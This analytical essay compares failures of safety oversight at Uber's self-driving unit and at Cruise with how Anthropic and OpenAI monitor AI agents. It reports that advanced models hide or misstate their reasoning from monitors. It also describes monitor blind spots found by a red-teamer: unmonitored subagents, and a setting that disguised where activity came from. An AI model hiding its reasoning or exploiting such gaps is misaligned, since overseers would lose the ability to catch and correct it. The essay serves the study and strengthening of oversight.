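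The NTSB counted the missing signature against Uber's safety culture, but the signature is weaker evidence than the unwatched video. The operator had almost certainly heard of the rule, and signing for it would not have kept her eyes on the road. Signatures help a company prove that it told an employee about a rule, which matters when it wants to dismiss that employee.

After the crash, Uber turned the phone and disciplinary policies into separate documents for each operator to acknowledge. It also gave the NTSB records of regular pre-employment and random drug tests. The test records are the better evidence of enforcement because they document something the company did repeatedly.

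### Gaze alerts and what they leave unchecked

After the crash, Uber introduced gaze alerts that automatically sent reports to supervisors, so checks no longer depended on a colleague speaking up. Uber told investigators that it used the system for coaching.

The system was a large improvement, but it could miss short glances or someone who faced the road while thinking about something else. It also did not cover the person in the passenger seat.

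It also left open whether supervisors did their job, which is where the old arrangement had failed. The NTSB doesn't report how many alerts the new system produced, how soon supervisors opened them, or how many led to any action. If most clips showed nothing worse than an operator glancing down a side street, supervisors could have become complacent too and started closing alerts without watching the clips.

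A trial manager can check that supervisors are doing their job by recording when each one opens a report and what they decide. A second person can then re-examine a few of the reports that supervisors closed without action, along with some randomly chosen video that triggered no alert.

### How much agent activity people review

AI companies also record far more than anyone watches. An AI agent's equivalent of the video is a transcript of what it read, wrote and did. In offline monitoring, an automated monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted and flags suspicious ones. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and February 2026 risk report both covered offline monitoring of Claude Code use inside the company.

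*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about the people who review this material. Pistillo and Mengesha work for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior and has tested automated monitors from both companies.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Automated monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Software filters and summarizes these, and people read about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the platform must produce 50 to 100 million a week, and people read about one in every one to two million of them.

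OpenAI's figures imply that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions were escalated for review. The two companies count different things, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI is more careful.

Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. OpenAI's automated monitor reportedly checks a session within 30 minutes of its end. In a case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

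These shares look alarmingly small, but reading more transcripts at random would barely help. Random checks would have worked at Uber if phone use was common, but serious misconduct by an agent may be very rare. If it occurs in 1 of every 100,000 transcripts, a weekly random sample of 50 would include a case about once every 38 years, while at least 500 cases would occur every week. The companies therefore have to let software choose which transcripts people read, and the checks depend mainly on how well it chooses.

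### Flags that nobody reads

Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarizing and human review steps. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), it also occasionally changes its filters without evaluating how many real cases the new version removes. Organizational drift could easily start this way. Reviewers notice at once when a new filter removes false alarms, because their work becomes easier, but they have no way to notice if it also removes real cases.

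Losses at each step multiply. Suppose that offline monitoring covers 95 percent of agent activity, the automated monitor flags 80 percent of the harmful transcripts it reads, later filters keep 70 percent of those, and reviewers recognize 90 percent of what reaches them:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.48

The company would catch fewer than half of the harmful transcripts, even though no single step looks terrible. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80 percent for its automated monitors, but without figures for the other steps, outsiders can't tell how much of the harmful activity a person eventually sees.

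Monitoring can also fail by not covering everything agents do. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring did not cover agents outside Claude Code, and that it missed the work of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Changing one setting made Claude Code activity appear to come from somewhere else.

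High average coverage can hide gaps like these. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored. Yet its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. In the runs behind two other cases that OpenAI reported, monitors covered only 20 percent of samples, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). OpenAI has since said that reviewing its stored logs of agent activity will take months. Like Uber's video, those logs are useful for investigating an incident, but they can't help prevent one until somebody reads them.

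A fault can stop flags from reaching reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case involving chats by human contractors, not agents. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flagged chats, so reviewers received no flags. Anthropic later had an AI model reread the raw transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk, more than half of them from Anthropic's own teams. While the logging was off, the flag count would have been zero, the same as if nothing dangerous had happened. A company should therefore treat a sudden drop in flags as a possible fault and check by sending a known dangerous example through the system.

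### Measures that would show review decaying

Four measures would show whether review is getting worse. The table sets out what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about each.

| Measure | Sign of decay | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of agent activity that an automated monitor reads | New kinds of work go unmonitored | Figures for its most-used internal platform only | An overall figure, but with important gaps |
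| Delay: time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix | Any of the three grows longer | Reviews "almost always" within a week; no figures for fixes | Monitor's reading time and details of individual incidents |
| Flags closed unread: share that no person examines | The share rises, or real cases turn up among them | About 99.95%, by calculation; no error rate | None |
| Planted cases missed: share of planted harmful transcripts that no person recognizes | The share rises | Results for automated monitors, none for human reviewers | None for human reviewers |

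Neither company regularly publishes these measures using a fixed definition, so outsiders can't track them over time. Other AI developers appear to have published nothing comparable.

The share of flags closed unread may rise because a better filter is discarding more false alarms. To check, a company has to have people read some of the discarded flags. This is a weak test on its own. If people read 300 discarded flags and find no real cases, the rate of real cases among discarded flags could still be as high as 1 percent, by the rule of three. With 100,000 discarded flags a week, that could mean 1,000 missed cases a week.

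Planted cases are more efficient. Pistillo and colleagues propose placing known flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airports already test screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories have to process samples for which only the testers know the correct results.

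No company has published such a test of the people who review flagged transcripts. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested people who answer approval prompts, which is a different job. A test of reviewers would probably overstate how well they catch flaws, because they may suspect a test and because the planted flaws can only be ones that somebody thought of. But if the company keeps the difficulty the same, a falling score would still be a warning that reviewers are catching less.

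To test the whole process, a company has to plant cases at the start, because a case handed directly to a reviewer skips the filters. With the invented rates above, about 53 percent of planted cases would reach a person, so the company would need to plant nine or ten a week for five to arrive. Those five would take up about a tenth of the reviewers' time if they read 50 transcripts a week.

Review delay is easier to measure, and it could reveal that reviewers are overwhelmed. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident producing 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to clear at 50 a week. This assumes people would read every flag, though at present they read about 1 in 2,000. In an emergency, a company would more likely assign extra staff or tighten the filters. Tighter filters would keep the delay short by discarding more flags, so delay is informative only when reported with the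 number of flags closed unread.

Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter, because a company's monitoring can change soon after a one-time inspection. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators. METR's account of its three weeks at Anthropic covered gaps in monitoring and ways to fool the automated monitors, but did not mention any check on how people handled the flags.

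## Giving someone the power to stop the trial

Finding out that monitors have stopped watching helps only if somebody acts on it, and the strongest action is to stop the trial. Uber's executives had the power to do this, and they grounded the test fleet at every site immediately after the crash. Before the crash, though, nobody in the unit had the sole job of judging whether testing on public roads was safe enough to continue.

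### Who was responsible for safety

Uber's safety team worked on the ride-hailing business. The Advanced Technologies Group had its own technical System Safety team but no separate division for operational safety, which includes who sits in the cars, for how long and under what supervision. According to the NTSB, the head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

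This was a conflict of interest, because a head of operations also has to get the testing done. A request for the safety manager to review the switch to one person per car would have gone to the head of operations. The NTSB doesn't trace any particular mistake to this double role, so we can only infer its effect on the crash.

The unit had company values, which Uber called norms, instead of a safety plan. IEEE Spectrum quoted the more reckless-sounding ones, such as "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter." The full list in the NTSB's operations report also includes "We do the right thing. Period." Neither norm would help a supervisor decide whether to ground a car that had just mounted a sidewalk. A supervisor needs a plan that specifies who makes that decision and what evidence they should look at.

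### The four parts of a safety management system

The safety management system, which the NTSB used as its standard, has four parts. The board found weaknesses at Uber in all of them.

| Part | Purpose | NTSB's finding on Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets methods, responsibilities and organizational structure | No corporate safety plan; Uber applied some existing policies, such as drug testing, only sporadically |
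| Safety risk management | Decides whether a risk needs a new control or a change to an existing one | Not comprehensive; too few backup safeguards around the driving software |
| Safety assurance | Keeps checking whether controls work and looks for new risks | Sporadic; Uber had the tools to oversee operators but did not oversee them properly |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and communicates with them about safety | Not always effective; operators did not individually acknowledge policies |

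The parts are meant to work as a loop. Under the safety policy, a named person outside operations would have had to approve the move to a single operator. Risk management would have started with a list of the second person's tasks, including watching the road, and a proposal for replacing each one. For assurance, somebody would have compared video from the weeks before and after the change. Promotion would have covered training for working alone and a way to report problems with it. If the video showed operators looking away more often, the change would have gone back to risk management, which could have restored the second person.

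The four findings overlap and are better read as one weakness than as four separate failures, because the unwatched video and the patchy enforcement of rules account for much of the table. A company can have all four parts of the system on paper and still drift, as NASA did while following its own procedures. The system helps mainly by assigning particular people to ask whether a safeguard still works and by requiring someone to answer them.

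### Pressure for miles and smooth rides

The NTSB established how Uber had organized safety and what it had failed to check. Most public information about why people in the unit were in a hurry comes from journalists, who relied on leaked documents and current and former employees. The board did not mention mileage targets or executive demonstrations in its statement of probable cause.

In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), former employees recall leaders telling operators throughout 2017 to "crush miles." Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, called the goals "pretty purposely outrageous." By late that year, Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. Barentine also said that managers' regular checks, ride-alongs and improvement plans for weak performers seemed to lapse in Tempe. This is one person's memory, published years later, but it is some evidence that supervision there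 had once been better.

Uber also had a target for how far its cars should go between human interventions. Wakabayshi (2018) reported in the New York Times article *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that the target in Arizona was 13 miles and that Uber was struggling to meet it in March 2018. The article was based partly on 100 pages of company documents. Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California. Boing Boing (2018) misreported Uber's 13-mile target as its average. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but no plausible difference in counting would fully explain a gap of more than 400 to 1.

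A target of this kind can discourage monitors from intervening. Suppose a car averages 13 miles between interventions, and its operators then stop taking over in one of every four doubtful situations. The average rises to about 17 miles with no improvement in the software. Uber acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives," as Business Insider noted in its 2018 investigation. That admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous complaints, because Uber had no reason to invent it.

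The third pressure was a planned ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. According to the Times, he had considered closing the unit before deciding that Uber needed it, and the Arizona team saw his visit as a critical chance to show progress. They hoped to drive him without any human intervention. Business Insider's sources called it "Dara's ride," expected it around April 2018, and said leaders feared for the project and their own high-paying jobs. Uber also planned to open a robotaxi service in Arizona by December, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

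Insiders disagreed about how much the ride mattered. Some thought it led managers to put comfort ahead of safety. One engineer instead blamed poor communication, saying that one team might not know that another had disabled a feature or that a feature had failed on the test track. This could happen without an ambitious boss, and it fits Rasmussen's point that people can rarely see what other departments have done to their defenses.

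Uber disputed parts of this. Some former employees told Business Insider that bonuses for reaching milestones drove bad behavior, and Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had since ended them. Several people told Wired they had heard that Uber cut the second operator to stretch its labor budget, and Uber said cost was not a factor. That could be true, since a company might make this change to drive more miles rather than to save money, but the operator ends up alone either way. Business Insider also wrote that Khosrowshahi canceled his April visit because of the crash, and Uber said the cancellation was unrelated.

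### Robbie Miller's email

On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, who headed the unit, to its vice president of software, and to five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* made the email public that December. According to Wired, Miller worked on Uber's self-driving trucks. He was about to leave for another job when he sent the email.

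Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage," usually because of the operator or the technology. A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and Uber's vehicles were hitting something about every 15,000 miles. Some operators seemed poorly vetted or trained, and people were rarely fired for repeated infractions. One car had driven along a sidewalk for several meters, and he said colleagues "essentially ignored" this until he spoke up. He had worked at Waymo when it was part of Google, and he would have expected the same incident there to ground the whole fleet, possibly for weeks.

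He asked Uber to put a second operator back in each car and to cut the fleet sharply. Halving the number of cars on the road would have freed enough operators to put two in each remaining car, so Uber could have met both requests without hiring anyone or ending the trial.

According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, none of the recipients replied, but Miller's superior told him the team would look into it. The Information said it had corroborated the claims with 15 former and five current employees. Uber sent both outlets a general statement about returning to the road safely that did not address the email.

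Miller reported damage nearly every other day, which would mean about 13 cases in one month, but the crash list that Uber gave the NTSB has only 37 crashes and incidents in a year and a half. The most likely explanation is that the list covers only autonomous mode. The Tempe operator spent about a third of her hours driving manually, and Miller may have counted every scrape. If so, a manager who looked only at autonomous crashes would have missed much of the evidence about how well operators drove.

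The timing makes the email look more prophetic than it was. Suppose the unit's leaders received one serious complaint a week, at random times. The chance that at least one of them arrived in any given five-day period is:

1 − e^(−5/7) ≈ 0.51

At that rate, about half of all crashes would have a warning in the five days before them, whether or not the warnings were any good. Business Insider also reports that a lead safety driver emailed Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash to complain about long hours and the loss of the second operator. That may be a separate email or a loose description of Miller's. Miller's email stands out because he named the lone operator and weak discipline as dangers before anyone had been killed, and the NTSB later criticized Uber's oversight on similar grounds.

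The email also reached people who could have stopped the trial. Five days is a short time for a large organization to investigate a complaint, and grounding the fleet over every angry email would have made testing impossible. But no rule required the recipients to answer by a deadline or take precautions in the meantime. A trial can easily have such a rule. For example, a complaint that alleges a specific danger could go to a named safety manager, who would have two days to reject it in writing, restrict the trial or pause it, and the trial would pause automatically if the manager did nothing.

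### What Uber changed

After the crash, Uber carried out an internal review and hired consultants for an external one. The internal review recommended building risk management into every phase of operations before going back on the road, and changing how Uber measured operators to reward safety. The consultants recommended a safety management system, a senior manager for operational safety, and a complete, up-to-date job description for every position.

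Uber set up a separate safety department and hired someone with long experience in safety management to run it. It moved the operational safety and training teams there from the operations department, so they no longer reported to the people running the tests. The new head of operational safety came from aviation and had already introduced a safety management system for a previous employer. Uber also formed a panel of outside safety advisers, which included a former head of NHTSA.

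Any employee could now report a concern and request a suspension of testing. This was an improvement on writing to seven executives without knowing whether any would reply. But someone else still had to approve the request, and the NTSB doesn't report how many requests employees made, who ruled on them, or whether Uber ever suspended testing as a result. This kind of reporting system can decay without anyone noticing, because a year with no requests could mean that staff have no worries or that they have stopped expecting an answer. An auditor could ask for the last five requests and what happened to each.

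By the time road testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had also limited the trial to the one-mile, 25 mph loop in Pittsburgh. The safety management system was still in its early stages when investigators visited in May 2019, and Uber expected to complete it by 2024. The board thought that the organizational changes might do more good in the long run than the technical ones, and it recommended that Uber finish all four parts of the system.

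Employees gave mixed accounts of whether the unit had changed. Khosrowshahi told a staff meeting "we have screwed up," according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. But Meyhofer and most of his closest colleagues stayed in charge. In September 2018, while the cars were still off the road, the unit's leaders heard that they needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019." In a later Business Insider report, some insiders doubted that Uber had fixed the causes of its dangerous practices, yet a leaked staff survey showed that employees felt good about the cars' safety. The survey presumably reached many more people than the ten the reporters interviewed, though employees may answer their employer's questions cautiously.

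### What the sale left unknown

In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles. By then, only about a third of the time scheduled for the safety management system had passed, counting from Uber's presentation to the NTSB in May 2019. There is no way to know whether Uber would have finished the system or how well it would have worked.

The driving record can't settle whether Uber's repairs worked either. Slow laps of a short loop with two people in the car are so much safer than night driving at 45 mph that a clean record there is weak evidence about the organization running them. Aurora's later record doesn't test those repairs, because it reflects Aurora's own management, software and choice of routes.

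The hardest test of an independent safety department is telling executives to postpone something they badly want. Uber's had only two years to face that test, and the public record doesn't show how it did. According to a report by The Information, quoted by Slashdot, a manager in the unit wrote to Khosrowshahi shortly before the sale that its cars struggled with simple routes and that somebody had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us." The complaint was mainly about slow progress, which could reflect poor engineering or greater caution. But two years after the repairs, a worried manager still thought it worth writing to the chief executive.

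The repairs are useful as a list of what experienced safety managers thought was missing, but they are not evidence that such measures work. A company that copies them should measure the results itself.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI companies make a similar decision each time they train or release a more capable model. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy originally defined levels of capability and the safeguards that had to be in place before a model reached each level. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide those safeguards in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research center on AI governance. The policy also created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, that officer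 and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough.

This was closer to an automatic stop than anything Uber had. The company's own leaders still decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a chief executive has to consider revenue as well as risk. But the company had fixed the consequence in advance, so that nobody would have to argue for a pause while it was racing to release a model.

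On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced this arrangement with version 3.0 of the policy and gave three reasons:

- Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Slower studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
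- Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which called the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible."

An Anthropic executive gave TIME a more direct reason, which Semafor quoted. The executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies did not, those companies would build the most capable models, and the world might be no safer.

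That argument has some force, but it would justify dropping almost any costly safeguard in a competitive industry. Uber, which was also behind its rivals, could have used it to justify removing its second operator. The argument about impossible requirements is weaker still, because a pause commitment exists for the case in which a company cannot build the safeguards it needs. Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants, advised against building the process at all in that situation. Openly withdrawing the promise was better than keeping it on paper while making the higher levels easy to comply with, an option Anthropic said it had rejected because it would undermine the policy's intent.

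Anthropic has replaced the pause with safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions, and their review becomes public. The announcement gives these reviewers no power to block a release. They can embarrass the company, which may be enough to make it delay a release if the delay costs little, but probably not if it costs billions.

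The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic replies in effect that it always meant the policy to change, and that it revised the policy before reaching the levels at which the hardest requirements would apply. It did not ignore a pause that was already due. But a promise to stop is valuable mainly because it holds when stopping becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that point approached.

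### Staff who want to hold models back

Nine months later, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) based this on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several described their leaders as out of touch with the risks.

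OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us," and cited a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what most employees at two large companies think. Still, the report is more useful than the accounts from Uber in one respect, because these employees spoke while their companies could still act on the warning. Most of Uber's insiders spoke to reporters after somebody had died, when it was easy to remember having been worried. Some of the concern is also public, whereas Miller's warning at Uber stayed private for nine months. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe,"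 quoting an essay by the company's chief executive.

So far the companies have held these models back from the public. That doesn't stop the trial, because employees and internal agents can still use them. One option under debate is to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would protect customers from direct misuse but leave the companies' own systems exposed. As Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An AI company therefore needs someone with the power to halt internal use and training as well as releases.

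### Drift or open change

Anthropic's decision in February was an open policy change, with a date, published reasons, and old and new texts that anyone can compare. Uber's lapsed drug tests and the supervisors' ride-alongs that Barentine remembered had none of these. But Anthropic could have made the change clearer. The announcement discusses the policy's structure at length without using the word "pause." Anthropic's list of versions links to a marked-up comparison for each of the next three revisions but not for version 3.0, the one that changed most.

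A policy can also drift even when its changes are made openly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions between April and July, after only four in its first two years. The company may just be correcting mistakes, but a series of small, well-explained changes can still add up to a much weaker policy. An auditor should therefore compare each version with the one from two years earlier as well as with the previous one.

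OpenAI's new requirements are a policy change in the other direction, if they work as its spokesperson described. The employees' fears are only a warning of drift, and the companies' response will be better evidence. One sign of drift would be a company releasing a model despite test results like those that held back an earlier one, without announcing a new standard. Another would be a change in who has to prove their case, as happened at NASA before the Columbia disaster. Anthropic says that when its biological tests gave ambiguous results, it assumed the worst and added safeguards. If it began to treat similar results as permission to go ahead, it would have weakened its safety standard even if the written policy stayed the same.

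One safeguard that Mills describes does seem to have decayed without anyone deciding to weaken it. Researchers have long relied on models writing out their reasoning, so that monitors can spot dangerous plans. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models increasingly hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Somebody at Uber had to approve switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but this safeguard weakened as the models improved, without anyone's approval. A company that reviews only its own decisions would therefore miss the change.

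## Reporting failures and assigning responsibility

Regulators can also stop a trial, but they need to know what is going wrong. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash, when Uber had already taken its fleet off the road. The state had never asked how Uber supervised its operators, so it had known almost nothing about this until then.

### Oversight in 2018

Arizona required very little of companies that kept an operator in their test cars. The cars needed registration and insurance, and the operators needed only an ordinary driver's license. An order the governor signed on March 1, 2018, set extra conditions for cars with nobody aboard. The state in effect relied on the operator as the main safeguard, but no official checked what operators did.

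Federal oversight was similarly weak. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, many of the self-assessments contained little useful information about safety.

After its investigation, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments mandatory and to keep evaluating them, including how well each company monitored its operators' attention. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing and to include a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, which experts would review before the state issued a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

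An application like this would have required Uber to explain how it would notice an operator who had stopped watching the road. But Uber could truthfully have described its cameras, spot-checks and phone ban, and a reviewer might well have approved the plan. The request for continuing evaluation was more valuable, because only a later check could have revealed that supervisors rarely watched the video.

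The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. It closed its recommendation to the administrators' association in December 2020, and the one to Uber, about finishing the safety management system, in April 2024, more than three years after Uber agreed to sell the unit. The NTSB gives no closing date for its two recommendations to NHTSA. It notes that no federal rule requires developers to manage safety risks when they test on public roads. Some states have written their own requirements, but many have not.

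### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA chose to collect crash reports instead. In June 2021 it ordered specific manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the robotaxi company Cruise describes the version of this reporting order in force in 2023. A company had to report a crash within one day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. If it later learned anything important, it had to update the report again the following month. On the form, NHTSA asked for a narrative with "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details."

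An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to the hospital or involve a pedestrian. The longer deadline gives companies more time to get the facts right and to decide how to present them. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

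The order requires companies to report crashes, but not problems with supervision, such as an operator who watches television or a safeguard the company has switched off. Companies also don't have to report near misses or the distance their cars have driven, which outsiders need to calculate a crash rate. If the order had existed before the Tempe crash, it would have produced something close to Uber's list of 37 crashes and incidents, in most of which another vehicle hit the test car.

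### The Cruise crash

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran a driverless robotaxi service in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk against the signal. She walked across the lane of an approaching Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The driver of a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and fled.

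The Cruise car hit the woman at nearly 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had designed the car to pull out of traffic after some collisions. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. The software never detected that a person was under the car, which stopped only because of a slipping wheel that the software did detect. She survived with severe injuries.

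*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering company Exponent. When Cruise announced the findings, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. Exponent's analysis contradicts this. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and the car would not have touched her if it had braked at that moment.

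Few human drivers could have reacted that quickly, but developers claim fast reactions as one of the main advantages of automated cars. The car also had earlier cues. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, and it tracked her and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision but did not account for that possibility.

Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. This is hard to dispute, because a person in the car would have felt the impact and would probably have kept the car still. Cruise's remote assistance workers connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then.

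### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the company knew about the dragging by early morning. Contractors at the scene had photographed a trail of blood behind the car. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted in the company's emergency channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise met with federal and state officials later that morning.

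The table shows what each audience learned.

| Audience | What Cruise first provided | When Cruise provided the full video or a full account |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, followed by a discussion of the dragging | October 3 |
| NHTSA | A video that did not play to the end | Video on October 3; written account on November 3 |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video that probably did not play properly | October 13 |
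| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | October 19 |
| Reporters | A short clip that ended before the dragging | Not in the first days after the crash |

Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video and let officials ask about it. In the NHTSA meeting, the connection failed. The presenter paused the video at the point of impact and never resumed it, and nobody described the rest. The presenter also said that moving a car with someone beneath it was the "last thing you would want to do." Quinn Emanuel accepted that he might have meant the rescue that followed, but an official who hadn't seen the end of the video could easily have concluded that the car had stayed still.

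Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later it filed its one-day crash report, which did not mention the dragging. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had drafted the report. A company lawyer and the communications director reviewed the draft. The lawyer had been in a meeting that morning where staff recognized how important the dragging was.

The ten-day report repeated the omission because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident, and in particular on the woman's condition. One answered "Unfortunately no," meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported nothing new. Cruise's procedure called for a second person to check a report only if the paralegal thought it needed an update, so nobody checked this one.

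The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, later accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days (*Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling*, 2023). Cruise replied that its employee had offered to show the full video during the first call. A commission analyst swore that he had not, but Quinn Emanuel found internal Cruise messages that supported the employee. Whether or not he offered the video, he could have described the dragging on the phone.

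### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise executives had spent the night trying to correct early news stories that blamed the company's car for the first collision, and they kept giving reporters an incomplete account after they knew about the dragging.

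The firm did not find that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise showed the full video to city officials and sent it to NHTSA on the first day, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do. But the firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV seemed not to have noticed the dragging.

In November 2024 Cruise accepted a harsher account, admitting that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A company may accept such wording to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't settle what each employee was thinking. But Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and the firm interviewed none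 of the officials who said that Cruise had misled them. The video makes it unlikely that there was a plan to conceal the dragging from everyone, but it doesn't explain why people who knew about the dragging let a written report leave it out.

Under the rules of California's utilities commission, a company can break its duty of honesty by omitting essential facts, whatever it intended. For incident reports, this is better than a rule that requires proof of intent, because a regulator can compare a report with the evidence much more easily than it can prove what the writer meant.

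### What the omission cost

Three authorities fined Cruise.

| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The fines total about $2.1 million. That is roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the woman, according to SFist's *Cruise fined $112,500 by CPUC over pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). The smallest fine, $112,500, was the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.

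Losing its permit damaged Cruise much more than the fines did, which made the suspension a far stronger deterrent. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless operations on October 24, 2023, but only because another agency happened to tell it about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and cut its workforce by 24 percent. It later went out of business, which was one of the reasons NHTSA gave for closing its safety investigation.

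NHTSA's settlement also required information that its general crash-reporting order does not. Every 90 days Cruise had to report its mileage in each zip code, its major software updates and its known traffic violations, ticketed or not. It also had to report the safety benchmarks it used, including any results that would require it to shrink its operations. NHTSA would have learned far more about a declining trial from these reports than from crash reports alone, but it required them only after it had stopped trusting Cruise.

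### Tesla's withheld narratives

Cruise left the most important fact out of the crash narrative. Tesla gave NHTSA its narratives but asked the agency to redact them as confidential business information, which kept the public, including journalists, researchers and city officials, from reading them until May 2026. This was a smaller failing than Cruise's because the regulator could still read the narratives.

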